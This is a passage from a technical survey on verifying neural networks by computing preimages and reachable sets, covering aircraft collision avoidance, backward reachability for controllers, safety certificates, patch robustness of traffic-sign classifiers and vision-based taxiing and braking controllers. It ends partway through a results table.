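The errors also compound, because every state that the analysis wrongly marks as reachable leads to further states at the next step. If each step enlarged the set by 1%, 40 steps would enlarge it by almost 50%. In the failed proof with position errors, for example, many cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right" whatever the previous advisory was, so the analysis could not rule out an aircraft that keeps reversing its turn until the intruder reaches it.

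### One preimage per advisory

Matoba and Fleuret propose replacing the cells with exact preimages:

1. Compute the preimage of each advisory once, using the layer-by-layer formulas.
2. Intersect each preimage with the states that are currently reachable. This divides those states by the advisory that the network actually gives.
3. Apply the motion for each advisory to its own part only, and combine the results.
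4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set includes a collision, stops changing, or reaches the end of the encounter.

If Ξ_i is the preimage of advisory i, and Ψ(i, S) is the set of states that can follow from S under that advisory, each round computes

R_t = Ψ(1, Ξ₁ ∩ R_{t−1}) ∪ … ∪ Ψ(5, Ξ₅ ∩ R_{t−1}).

In the example with the moving point, this gives two triangles with a total area of 0.25, and neither contains (0.9, 0.9).

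### Comparing the costs

For each network, with |C| cells and n advisories, the grid method needs |C| × n verifications, whereas the new method needs n preimages. For HorizontalCAS, that means 200 preimages instead of 14.8 billion verifications. If a preimage takes about as much computation as one verification, as Matoba and Fleuret conjecture, the new method would require far less in total.

The comparison is less favourable in practice, because checking a tiny cell is much easier than the worst case. Julian and Kochenderfer's checks took about 55 microseconds each. Their 227 hours would allow 68 minutes for each of the 200 preimages, but Matoba and Fleuret's exact method averaged 1 hour 46 minutes on the VCAS networks. The networks and hardware differ, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect the exact method to be faster. A newer tool such as Hyperlyve could change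 the result. It listed every region of a larger ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds, and one such list gives the preimages of all five advisories.

Matoba and Fleuret treat the later steps, intersection and motion, as taking little computation, but each round can cut the reachable set into more pieces. If the five preimages contain 100 polytopes in total, one reachable polytope could become 100 after one round and 10,000 after two. Most of these intersections would be empty, but the method doesn't limit the number that remain, whereas a grid can never have more pieces than it has cells.

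### What the exact method has and hasn't shown

Matoba and Fleuret ran only a small part of this procedure. They trained a network with 16 hidden neurons that matches the table about 96% of the time, fixed the angle between the aircraft, and computed the exact preimages of the five advisories in the remaining two dimensions. They did not report running the full loop, so the support for the claim that exact preimages make the safety analysis less pessimistic is the argument and the measured share of straddling cells.

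Their smaller networks are useful in themselves, because fewer neurons mean fewer activation patterns. They trained the networks to pick the right advisory rather than to reproduce every score in the table. They also used the problem's mirror symmetry. Reflecting an encounter turns the correct "left" into "right", so a network has to learn only half the cases. With both changes, a single layer of 24 neurons matched the table more than 97% of the time, close to the accuracy of Julian and Kochenderfer's five-layer networks.

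A map of the preimages can also reveal faults that an accuracy figure does not show. In one of Julian and Kochenderfer's plots, Matoba and Fleuret noticed islands of "strong right" inside a region of "weak right". These islands do not appear in the original table. A pilot crossing one could receive a strong warning, then a weaker one, then a strong one again while the danger steadily falls.

Matoba and Fleuret state that their algorithm never wrongly reports a state as reachable. This is true only if Ψ is also exact. When aircraft turn, their positions depend on sines and cosines of the angles, so the successors of the states in a polytope generally do not form a polytope. Julian and Kochenderfer enclosed them in boxes, and an exact preimage does not remove the error the boxes introduce. The result also depends on the turn rates the model allows for each aircraft.

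### Working backwards from a collision

The methods described so far follow the aircraft forwards in time. Backward reachability starts from the collision instead and finds every state that could lead to it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the advantage with a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A forward method that encloses all possible positions in one convex set has to include the space between the two routes, where the obstacle is. The backward set contains only states that lead to the obstacle. If it does not overlap the starting region, the robot is safe.

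Suppose the collision region for the point that moves left under A and right under B is the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8. A cannot move the point into this corner from inside the square. B could do so only from states where x₁ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0.8, but the network outputs A for those states because x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.1. The backward set is therefore empty, which proves that no state in the square leads to the corner in one step.

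Many controllers output a number, such as an acceleration, instead of choosing from a list. Kotha and colleagues study one that moves an object along a line, a standard problem known as the double integrator. If p is the position, v the velocity and u the acceleration that the network commands, the next state is

p′ = p + v + 0.5u and v′ = v + u.

This motion is linear, so it can serve as one more layer of the network. Extra neurons carry p and v past the controller to that layer. The combined network maps the current state to the next one. The preimage of the obstacle under this network is the set of states that hit it one step later. Joining ten copies gives a 21-layer network whose preimage of the obstacle contains the states that hit it after ten steps. Proving that a vehicle avoids the obstacle throughout that time requires showing that its starting region misses all ten preimages, one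 for each number of steps from one to ten.

Rober, Katz and colleagues work with a range of possible commands, as in Rober's earlier method, so they don't have to propagate sets backwards through the controller. To keep that range narrow, they first ignore the network and find a box of states from which *some* permitted command would lead to a collision with the obstacle. They then use ordinary forward methods to bound the network's command within that box only.

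### How looseness grows with each step

If a method encloses the states one step before a collision and then works backwards from that enclosure, its error carries into every further step. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees each step, and the unsafe set is an upright square. One step earlier, the unsafe states form a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. Each further step back doubles the area again, so after ten steps the enclosure has 1,024 times the area of the true set. The true set is an upright square again by then, so a method that treated all ten steps as one calculation could enclose it exactly.

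*Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies forward analysis, distinguishes the same two approaches. "Concrete" analysis keeps only a range for each variable after every step, so it loses the connections between variables. "Symbolic" analysis carries linear bounds, expressed in terms of the starting state, through all the steps. This preserves many of the connections but makes each problem larger.

### INVPROP on two control problems

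Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBreach-LP, a method from Rober and colleagues that repeatedly solves linear programs. In the double integrator test, the obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, and both methods work back ten steps. Even with the input domain split, ReBreach-LP's enclosure had 4,021 times the volume of the true preimage, and it took 42.9 seconds to compute. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds without splitting, and its enclosure had 1.46 times the true volume.

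INVPROP did better largely because, unlike ReBreach-LP, it uses the obstacle to narrow the range of every neuron and then repeats this with the narrower ranges. The repetition alone reduced the volume of its ten-step enclosure by about four orders of magnitude. DRIP, a later method, uses the obstacle to narrow the input range, but it became numerically unstable over ten steps, so Kotha and colleagues left it out of the main comparison.

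The second problem involves a drone with four rotors, whose state consists of three position and three velocity coordinates. Here the methods enclosed the drone's position in a box:

| Method | Volume of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReBreach-LP, one piece | 64 | 11.8 s |
| ReBreach-LP, 15,625 pieces | 0.064 | 662.2 s |
| INVPROP | 0.0000249 | 213.8 s |

INVPROP's box is about 2,570 times smaller than ReBreach-LP's best one. Kotha and colleagues give a factor of 257 in the text, which does not match the volumes they report. They did not estimate the true volume for the drone, so the table ranks the methods but does not show how close INVPROP came to the exact set.

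### When the motion is nonlinear

Both problems use linear motion. For a car that steers, the next position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so a method also has to bound the motion. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that no scalable algorithm computes backward reachable sets directly for such systems.

Akinwande and colleagues enclose each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear bounds and combine these with a mixed-integer description of the controller. Their algorithm, DRiPy, extends DRIP's repeated narrowing of the domain to nonlinear motion. It computes a box around the states that may lead to the target, then repeats the computation with that box as the new domain. The smaller domain gives tighter bounds on both the controller and the motion.

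They compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, an earlier method from Rober, Katz and colleagues, over five steps. These are the results for the smallest controller of each system:

| System | HyBReach-MILP: volume | Time | DRiPy: volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating mass | 0.144 | 1.1 s | 0.042 | 5.2 s |
| Car | 1,840 | 5,501 s | 40 | 1,898 s |
| Aircraft orientation | 373,000 | 1,872 s | 125 | 1,166 s |

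On the two harder systems, DRiPy returned far smaller boxes than HyBReach-MILP and finished sooner. HyBReach-MILP often hit the time limit on these systems, which made its boxes larger than they would have been with more time.

Akinwande and colleagues also combined forward and backward analysis. For a 50-step car problem, they computed 47 steps forwards from the starting states and three steps backwards from the unsafe ones. The car is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set does not overlap any of the backward sets. With the largest controller, the combined method took 409 seconds to prove safety and another 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal. Forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to prove both. On the cart, the combined method was several times slower than forward analysis because the problem was already easy. On the aircraft, it was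 faster at proving that the aircraft avoids unsafe states but slower at proving that it reaches its goal.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) instead describes the sets with hybrid zonotopes, in which some entries of β must be −1 or 1. Each choice of these entries gives a different convex piece, so one compact description can represent a non-convex set with many pieces.

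### States that certainly reach a goal

Proving that a vehicle reaches its goal requires an under-approximation. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2025) builds one from small boxes. The method samples a state that reaches the goal in a given number of steps, then solves a mixed-integer program to find the nearest state that might miss it. Every closer state is certain to reach the goal. In the small network, if the goal is to output A, the sampled point (0.8, 0) gives a square that extends 0.3 in each direction, because the nearest states where the network does not output A are just to the left of x₁ = 0.5.

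They tested this on a simulated robot moving in a plane over seven steps. The table shows how much of the true set the boxes covered, estimated by sampling:

| Boxes per step | Coverage at step 1 | Coverage at step 7 | All steps together | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 min |
| 15 | 85% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 min |
| 25 | 96% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 min |

Sidrane and Tumova proved that every state in one starting square reaches the goal when they used 15 or 25 boxes per step. They could not prove this with five boxes, although the robot and its controller were the same. The method treats all the steps back from the goal as one problem, which limits the build-up of errors but becomes slow. The seventh step alone took more than half the total time.

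Akinwande and colleagues instead propose a candidate box and use forward analysis to check that all its states reach the goal. In their most successful version, they sample states from an over-approximation, keep those that reach the goal, and look for a large box within the region they span. On the cart, their own implementation of BURNS found a set about 1.7 times as large as the sampling method did, but took 33 seconds compared with 9. On the car, BURNS returned no set with positive volume, while the sampling method succeeded in 137 seconds. On the aircraft, BURNS had difficulty finding any starting samples in the six-dimensional domain.

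An under-approximation can also help an engineer choose commands. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) first computes a set of states from which the goal is certainly achievable, then uses an optimiser to find a sequence of commands that reaches the goal.

### Training on enumerated violations

Preimages can also help to train a network whose purpose is to certify safety. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, from October 2026, concerns a network V that labels a state as safe when V(x) ≤ 0. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis is the theory behind such functions, which measure the worst violation of a safety limit that lies ahead of each state. If f(x) is the next state under a fixed backup controller, the certificate is valid when two conditions hold for every state with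 V(x) ≤ 0:

- The state x is within the safety limits.
- V(f(x)) ≤ 0, so the next state also counts as safe.

Together these conditions guarantee that a system starting in the certified region stays within the limits forever. A violation is a state that V labels as safe but that breaks one of the conditions.

An earlier training method searches for violations by following gradients, which finds isolated points and can miss whole regions. The new method enumerates regions of violations. Like RF-ProVe, it uses randomised decision trees to find boxes, which here are meant to cover most of the violations. It samples states from these boxes, keeps those that are violations, and trains V to correct them. When it finds no new violations for a while, a mixed-integer verifier checks the whole domain and either certifies V or returns another counterexample.

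Errors in the boxes matter less here than in RF-ProVe. The program checks every sampled state before training on it, so a box that includes valid states only wastes some samples. The boxes do not affect the final proof either, because the verifier checks V without relying on them.

The researchers compared the two training methods on five tasks, with a limit of 150 minutes. "Region" is the estimated share of truly safe states that the certificate includes. The results are averages over three random starting points.

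| Task | Gradient search: region | Time | Enumeration: region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Pole on a cart | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |
| Model racing car | none | over the limit | 61.6% | 1,729 s |

Enumeration was faster on every task. Its certified region was slightly smaller for the pole on a cart, although the abstract reports larger regions on all tasks. The researchers attribute the smaller region to the task's curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly. On each of the first three tasks, the two methods' regions differ by less than one percentage point, so the large improvements are on the robot arm and the racing car.

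A further test suggests that the boxes themselves help. When the researchers sampled states from the whole domain instead, training on the robot arm produced no certificate within 5,000 rounds, compared with about 2,100 rounds to produce one with the boxes. On the simpler pendulum, the boxes only reduced training from 1,934 rounds to 1,563.

The researchers then used the racing car's certificate while the car was driving. Before each steering command takes effect, a program predicts the next state. If V labels that state as safe, the command goes ahead, and otherwise the backup controller steers. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the ordinary controller alone crashed every time and the backup controller alone crashed four times. When the program used the certificate to choose between them, the car completed all five runs without a collision, and the program overrode 58% of the commands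 on average. A real one-tenth-scale car also drove around six obstacles on a previously unseen track.

These runs are too few to estimate how often the car would crash. The proof applies to a learned model of the car's motion under the backup controller, and it extends to the real car only if that model is exact throughout the certified region. The simulated car also responded to steering commands 0.11 seconds late, a delay the verified model did not include. To compensate, the researchers predicted where the car would be when each command took effect and made the car brake whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified region.

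## Image classifiers: traffic signs, patches and unfamiliar inputs

The controllers and collision avoidance systems described so far take at most eight numbers as input, while a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Preimage methods for image classifiers therefore split on neurons rather than inputs, and these classifiers have many neurons.

Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on two small classifiers for images of this size. The fully connected network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons each. The convolutional network applies 32 filters at each of 30 × 30 positions, so its first layer alone has 28,800 neurons. The convolutional network is harder to analyse because the number of splits depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the number of weights. Its filters reuse the same weights at every position, so the layer sizes imply fewer than 50,000 weights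 in total, compared with over a million in the fully connected network.

### Letting only a patch vary

The problem is smaller if only the pixels in a small rectangular patch of a fixed photograph can change, each to any colour. The preimage is then the set of patch colourings that leave the network's label unchanged. A 3 by 3 patch has 27 free values, one for each of the three colour channels of each pixel, and a 6 by 6 patch has 108. The other pixels are constant, so the preimage's volume is measured in 27 or 108 dimensions.

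Many neurons in the convolutional network's first layer become constants too. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels at a time, so a 3 by 3 patch can affect the filters' outputs at no more than 5 by 5 positions. At most 800 of the layer's 28,800 neurons can therefore vary, or 2,048 for a 6 by 6 patch. The patch's influence spreads in later layers. In the fully connected network, every first-layer neuron receives the patch's pixels.

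Even the smallest patch has far too many fillings to test one by one. With 256 brightness levels per colour, a 3 by 3 patch has 256²⁷ fillings, or about 10⁶⁵.

For example, the small two-input network classifies the input (0.8, 0.1) as A. If a patch covers x₁, so that x₁ can be anything from −1 to 1 while x₂ stays at 0.1, the preimage of A is 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, which is 25% of the possible values. If the patch covers x₂ instead, the network outputs A for every value of x₂ from −1 to 1.

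### Traffic signs under a ten-minute limit

Björklund and colleagues took equal numbers of images from every class in GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs. They placed patches of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels at random positions and gave each tool ten minutes per patch. An under-approximation counted as complete if it covered an estimated 90% of the preimage. They extended the original PREMAP to support convolutional networks and also tested ProbSpec, which splits only the input box.

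Some cases are easy because the first polytope already reaches the target. The "hard" cases are those where at least one tool had to split.

| Network | Tool | Completed, all cases | Completed, hard cases | Average time, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 50% | 32% | 310 s |
| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 85% | 79% | 109 s |
| Fully connected | ProbSpec | 29% | 4% | 396 s |
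| Convolutional | PREMAP | 36% | 30% | 392 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 70% | 68% | 204 s |
| Convolutional | ProbSpec | 13% | 5% | 488 s |

The completion rates imply that roughly three quarters of the cases for the fully connected network were hard, and over 90% of those for the convolutional one, so PREMAP2's advantage doesn't come from easy images. ProbSpec's low scores were predictable, since halving the range of one of 27 or more pixel values rarely stabilises many neurons.

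The runs on the convolutional network tended to succeed almost completely or fail badly. PREMAP2 covered 71% of the preimage on average and completed 70% of the cases. Since each completed case reached at least 90% coverage, the others can't have averaged much above 30%.

Over-approximations were much easier because the whole box of fillings is often already close enough to the preimage. All three tools completed at least 85% of the cases for both networks. In the few hard cases, PREMAP2 completed 61% for the fully connected network and 50% for the convolutional one, compared with 4% and 0% for the original PREMAP.

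Björklund and colleagues also compared patches centred within 10 pixels of the middle of the image with patches further out. Central patches were clearly harder on both the traffic signs and a collection of photographed house numbers, because the sign or digit is in the middle. Some house-number images have other digits near the edges, which the network has to learn to ignore.

### A sunbeam on a stop sign

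A patch can have an irregular shape and allow only some colours. One of the physical examples that motivated Björklund and colleagues is a sunbeam falling across a sign, which they modelled as a jagged triangle of pixels on a GTSRB stop sign. Sunlight can only brighten the sign, so each pixel in the triangle ranges from its value in the photograph to pure white. All other pixels stay fixed.

PREMAP2 proved nothing at first, because its bounds were too loose to certify any filling. Coverage then rose quickly and slowed near the 90% target. A user who stops during the initial delay therefore gets an empty set.

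The box contains every sunbeam that fits within the triangle. It also contains many patterns that no sunbeam could make, because each pixel can brighten independently, while a real beam brightens neighbouring pixels by similar amounts. If the polytopes covered the whole box, these extra patterns wouldn't matter, because the proof would include the real beams. If they covered only part of it, someone would have to check whether the realistic beams lie inside the polytopes.

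### What a share of safe fillings proves

Coverage measures how well PREMAP2 did, while the share of fillings that keep the label is a property of the network. If 99% of fillings keep the label and the polytopes cover 90% of those, PREMAP2 has proved that about 89% of all fillings keep it.

Neither percentage shows that the network can withstand an attacker. Under the definitions in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), adversarial robustness requires that no allowed change alters the label, while probabilistic robustness only requires that the share of changes that do so stays below a chosen limit. If 1% of the fillings of a 3 by 3 patch change the label, that is about 10⁶³ fillings. An attacker who tries fillings at random needs 100 attempts on average to find one, and an attacker who follows the network's gradients may need far fewer.

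A high share can also be much easier to achieve than full robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for some problems, a classifier can withstand all but an arbitrarily small share of changes with almost no loss of accuracy and no more training data than ordinary learning needs. Withstanding every change can require arbitrarily more data. A network that is safe for 99% of fillings may therefore still be far from reaching 100%.

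The share is more informative about accidental damage, where nobody is searching for the worst case, but it depends on which kinds of damage are likely. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the probability of a wrong label as an integral over a chosen distribution of changes. By default, PREMAP2 uses the uniform distribution, which gives every colour value an independent random level. Typical fillings therefore look like coloured static, which is a fair model of faulty camera pixels but a poor model of mud or a sticker.

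Plain patches are very rare in this distribution. The chance that all 27 values of a 3 by 3 patch fall in the brightest tenth of their range is 10⁻²⁷. The network could misclassify the sign under every nearly white sticker, and its safe share would still round to 100%.

PREMAP2's weights only partly correct this problem. In the test on a dark photograph, each patch's weight was the product of one factor per pixel. This makes dark patches count for more, but it still treats neighbouring pixels as independent, so it does not favour plain stickers over random noise.

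### When the attacker chooses the position

PREMAP2 analyses one patch position at a time. Patch attacks are usually defined, as in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), as letting the attacker place the patch anywhere and change every pixel inside it. A 3 by 3 patch has 900 possible positions in a 32 by 32 image. PREMAP2 averages 204 seconds per position for the convolutional network, so checking them all would take about 51 hours per image and would still leave some ways of filling the patch unproved.

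Work on certified defences uses a stricter measure. *CertMask* (2025), which protects a classifier by masking parts of the image, reports the fraction of test images whose label provably stays the same whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed. An image with 99% safe fillings adds nothing to this score. The tests include images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches covering up to 3% of the image, so such guarantees are possible on much larger images than PREMAP2 has handled. However, such a defence changes how the system classifies images, whereas PREMAP2 analyses an existing network unchanged.

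In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) consider all patch positions in one calculation for an existing network. They divide the image into groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups, each by a distance of at most ε. An exact formulation needs an on/off variable for every group. They replace these variables with the single condition that the distances in all the groups add up to at most kε. Every permitted attack meets this condition, so a proof for the larger set of changes that meet it also covers the permitted attacks.

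They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, with groups of four pixels and k = 1. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to resist attacks, the method certified 91% of 100 images, compared with 70% for the best older verifier. The older verifiers' task was harder because it allowed changes to the whole image. On a larger network with ordinary training, two of the older verifiers still did better, certifying 84% compared with 69% for the new method.

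The 91% figure covers a much weaker attack than a sticker, because with ε = 0.1 no pixel can change by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. Each proof also rules out only one chosen wrong label. The groups have fixed positions, so the k = 1 guarantee doesn't cover a patch that straddles two groups.

### Ranking parts of an image

Preimages can also show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. A common approach is to cover part of the image and see whether the label changes, but the result depends on what covers it. In the small network, replacing x₁ = 0.8 with 0.6 leaves the label at A, while replacing it with 0 changes the label to B. Measuring the share of safe fillings, the replacement values that keep the label, avoids having to choose one. This share is 25% for x₁ and 100% for x₂, so x₁ matters more.

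Björklund and colleagues applied this idea to a speed-limit sign, with 4 by 4 patches on a grid. The share of safe fillings was slightly lower for a patch near the digit 5. More of the area around the digit stood out in the coverage PREMAP2 reached within ten minutes and in the number of splits it made. The researchers think the network's behaviour is more complicated there because other speed-limit signs differ only in the first digit.

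To test the pixel rankings against a known answer, they made images with a traffic sign in one quadrant and unrelated pictures in the other three, then trained a network to classify the sign. A good ranking should put the most important pixels in the sign's quadrant. On 20 images, they compared PREMAP2 with three established explanation methods, SHAP, LIME and LRP. SHAP and LIME estimate each region's influence by covering regions in many combinations, while LRP passes the network's score back through the layers to individual pixels.

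The patches that PREMAP2 ranked by volume were always in the correct quadrant. But in about a fifth of cases it found no patch that could change the label, so it could not rank the patches by volume. Using running time to break ties brought its results close to SHAP's, which were the best of the three other methods. LIME marked many irrelevant areas, and LRP often marked edges in the wrong quadrants.

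These results are a weak argument for using preimages, because the volumes in the ranking are sampling estimates. A program could estimate them by running the network on random fillings, without proving anything. Verification mainly contributes its running time, which is an indirect measure of importance. PREMAP2 can spend ten minutes on each patch, while the established methods took a few seconds at most. The test also checks only whether important pixels lie in the right quarter of the image, not whether they are ordered correctly within it.

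### Inputs unlike the training data

An ordinary classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, including pictures of things absent from its training data. One remedy is to add an extra score for "unfamiliar" and train the network to raise it on inputs far from the ordinary examples. The network then accepts an input only when an ordinary class scores higher than "unfamiliar". The preimage is the set of all accepted inputs, and it shows whether the network rejects unfamiliar inputs everywhere or only at the points someone tested.

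Kotha and colleagues built a small example in two dimensions. The familiar data form two separate clusters of points, one per class. For the unfamiliar data, they drew random points from the surrounding square and discarded any that were close to a familiar point. With ordinary scores y₀ and y₁ and the extra score y₂, the network accepts an input if

max(y₀, y₁) ≥ y₂.

This condition means "y₀ ≥ y₂ or y₁ ≥ y₂", but INVPROP requires inequalities that all hold at once. They therefore added a layer that computes the maximum of y₀ and y₁ with a ReLU, as is done for max-pooling, which turns the condition into a single linear inequality. Their appendix instead mentions a 90% confidence threshold, which would be stricter.

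INVPROP split the square into quarters and bounded the accepted inputs in each quarter along 40 directions. This took 12.0 seconds on a GPU and produced a set with 1.14 times the area of the true one. The network provably rejects every input outside this set and probably, but not certainly, accepts any given input inside it.

PREMAP2 can also prove acceptance. On the same network, Björklund and colleagues computed an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds and an under-approximation with 90% coverage in 6.9 seconds, using only a CPU. Together, the two approximations divide the square into inputs the network certainly rejects, inputs it certainly accepts, and a zone between them with about a fifth of the area of the accepted set.

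"Certainly accepts" describes the network's decision, which could be wrong. To judge the detector, an engineer has to check that the accepted region doesn't extend far beyond the clusters, which is easy on a two-dimensional map. Running the network on a single new input gives the decision immediately, so the preimage is useful only for claims about whole regions.

This experiment does not show that the approach works for images. Forty evenly spaced directions enclose a flat shape well but would barely constrain a region in 3,072 dimensions. The training data would also be hard to produce, because random pixel arrays look like static, while the unfamiliar inputs that matter are photographs of unexpected things. Kotha and colleagues describe the experiment as a simple proof of concept.

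### The dispute over pixel-space preimages

Researchers disagree about whether preimages of image classifiers are worth computing. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* leaves image datasets out of its tests partly because they lack the meaning that a controller's inputs have, which makes them less useful for safety analysis. Another reason is that existing tools already struggle with the eight inputs of Dubinsrejoin, so images would make the problem harder without adding insight. Björklund and colleagues, by contrast, treat patches as a practical application with a clear physical meaning.

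The objection about meaning holds for the polytopes themselves. An engineer can understand a condition on a pole's angle and speed, and can design a backup controller for the states outside it, but can learn almost nothing from an inequality on a weighted sum of 108 colour values. RF-ProVe's boxes would be simpler but no more helpful, because each comes from at most five comparisons and so would restrict at most five of the 108 values.

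But a set can help answer a useful question even if nobody can read its description. An engineer can understand the input domain "any sticker in this square" and the claim that the label never changes within it. Nakagawa and colleagues defend patches on similar grounds. The more common test allows a small change to every pixel, which in the physical world would mean altering everything in the camera's view.

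The argument about difficulty is weaker, because the number of inputs is a poor guide to how hard a preimage is to approximate. With ReLU splitting and a ten-minute limit, PREMAP2 covered only 47% of the preimage on Dubinsrejoin, but it reached 90% in most of the traffic-sign cases, which had at least 27 free values. A patch usually doesn't change the label, so the label's preimage nearly fills the box, whereas the preimage of a controller's action may be a small and complicated part of its domain.

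Björklund and colleagues' case is strongest when the polytopes cover every possible filling of the patch, because they then include any real sticker that fits in it. Their experiments stop at 90% coverage. Most possible fillings look like static, so covering 90% of them does not show that the polytopes include real stickers.

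## From pixels to the safety of the whole system

To check the preimage of "stop sign", an engineer would have to compare it with the set of pixel arrays that show a stop sign. Nobody can write that set down, because the same sign looks different at dusk, in rain or behind a branch, and no known list of inequalities on pixel values separates all these images from the rest. The parking task was easier to check because the correct region was a square on a map.

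Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. This requirement is easy to understand but isn't mathematically precise, because the images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. The safety of the whole vehicle is often easier to define. As Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, a lane is hard to describe by pixel brightness, but the requirement to stay in it is clear. Researchers have therefore tried to define safety using quantities such as distance, position and steering angle instead of pixels.

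### A camera model in front of the classifier

Let s describe a physical situation, such as a vehicle's position and the lighting, and let g(s) be the image the vehicle's camera would take. If f is the classifier, f(g(s)) is its output in that situation. The preimage of a class under f∘g is a set of situations rather than a set of images. If f and g are both feed-forward networks, so is f∘g, and it may have only a few inputs.

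The small network can serve as the classifier for a vehicle that approaches an obstacle. Its camera has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and class A means "clear". Let d be the distance to the obstacle, from 0 to 40 metres, and let z describe the lighting, from −1 for deep shadow to 1 for strong glare. The camera model g is

x₁ = d/20 − 1 and x₂ = z.

The classifier outputs class A ("clear") where x₁ ≥ 0.5 or x₁ + |x₂| ≥ 1. Substituting the camera model into these inequalities shows that it outputs "clear" in situations where d ≥ 30 or d ≥ 40 − 20|z|.

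Suppose the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, so the road is clear only where d ≥ 25. The engineer can now compare this set with the set where the classifier outputs "clear". In ordinary light, the classifier outputs "blocked" between 25 and 30 metres, which causes unnecessary braking. The dangerous errors occur where |z| is above 0.75. At z = 0.9, for example, the classifier outputs "clear" from 22 metres. The engineer could retrain the network or prevent the vehicle from driving in such light.

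The result depends on g. If the engineer allows driving only when |z| is at most 0.7, the classifier never outputs "clear" below 26 metres in the model. But if the real camera makes the first pixel brighter by 0.1 than the model predicts, every boundary moves two metres closer to the obstacle, and "clear" can appear at 24 metres. The vehicle is then unsafe, even though the proof about the model is still correct.

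### A learned camera for a taxiing aircraft

Such a simple formula can rarely describe a real camera, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a neural network to serve as g. (Sydney Katz is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) Their controller steers an aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. Another network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

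They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator along 200 metres of one runway and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on these images. A GAN trains one network to distinguish generated images from training images, and another to generate images that the first misclassifies. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position, its heading error and two latent variables, which are numbers meant to capture other differences between images, such as the position of the painted dashes. Most verifiers could not handle the generator's architecture, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate the generator.

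They joined the simpler generator to the controller and divided the aircraft's possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all allowed values of the latent variables. The researchers then followed the aircraft from cell to cell, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for collision avoidance. They proved that an aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. It settles near the centre within 16 seconds from any starting point within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading.

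The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To find out what it might miss, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another candidate generator left out large parts of the centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it could have been valid without covering an ordinary view of the runway.

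This test compares the generator with its own training images, so it doesn't measure how well the generator matches a real camera or another runway. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced odd images near the limits. The latent variables have no physical units, so it is hard to tell which real conditions this change excluded.

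### Emergency braking and more faithful generators

Cai and colleagues analysed two or three control steps as one large network, which reduced the error that builds up in the grid. For the taxiing aircraft, the final reachable set had 240 cells, compared with 661 under the earlier method. They also studied a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle, using 32-by-32-pixel images and a grid of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed.

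Analysing one step at a time proved none of these cells safe, not even those for an almost stationary car far from the obstacle. The car moves so little in 0.05 seconds that its new position may only just enter the next cell. The analysis then has to treat that whole cell as reachable, including its far edge, and after enough steps the reachable cells extend to the obstacle. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe but left 3,868 undecided.

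Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all the undecided cells by combining several methods. Forward analysis proved 2,208 of them safe and backward reachability another 1,105, while tighter bounds and further splitting settled most of the rest. They also replaced the GAN with a different kind of generator for colour images, which they call a stochastic world model. Its extra inputs are physical quantities describing conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a proof covers a known set of conditions.

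| Generator | Verification by | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
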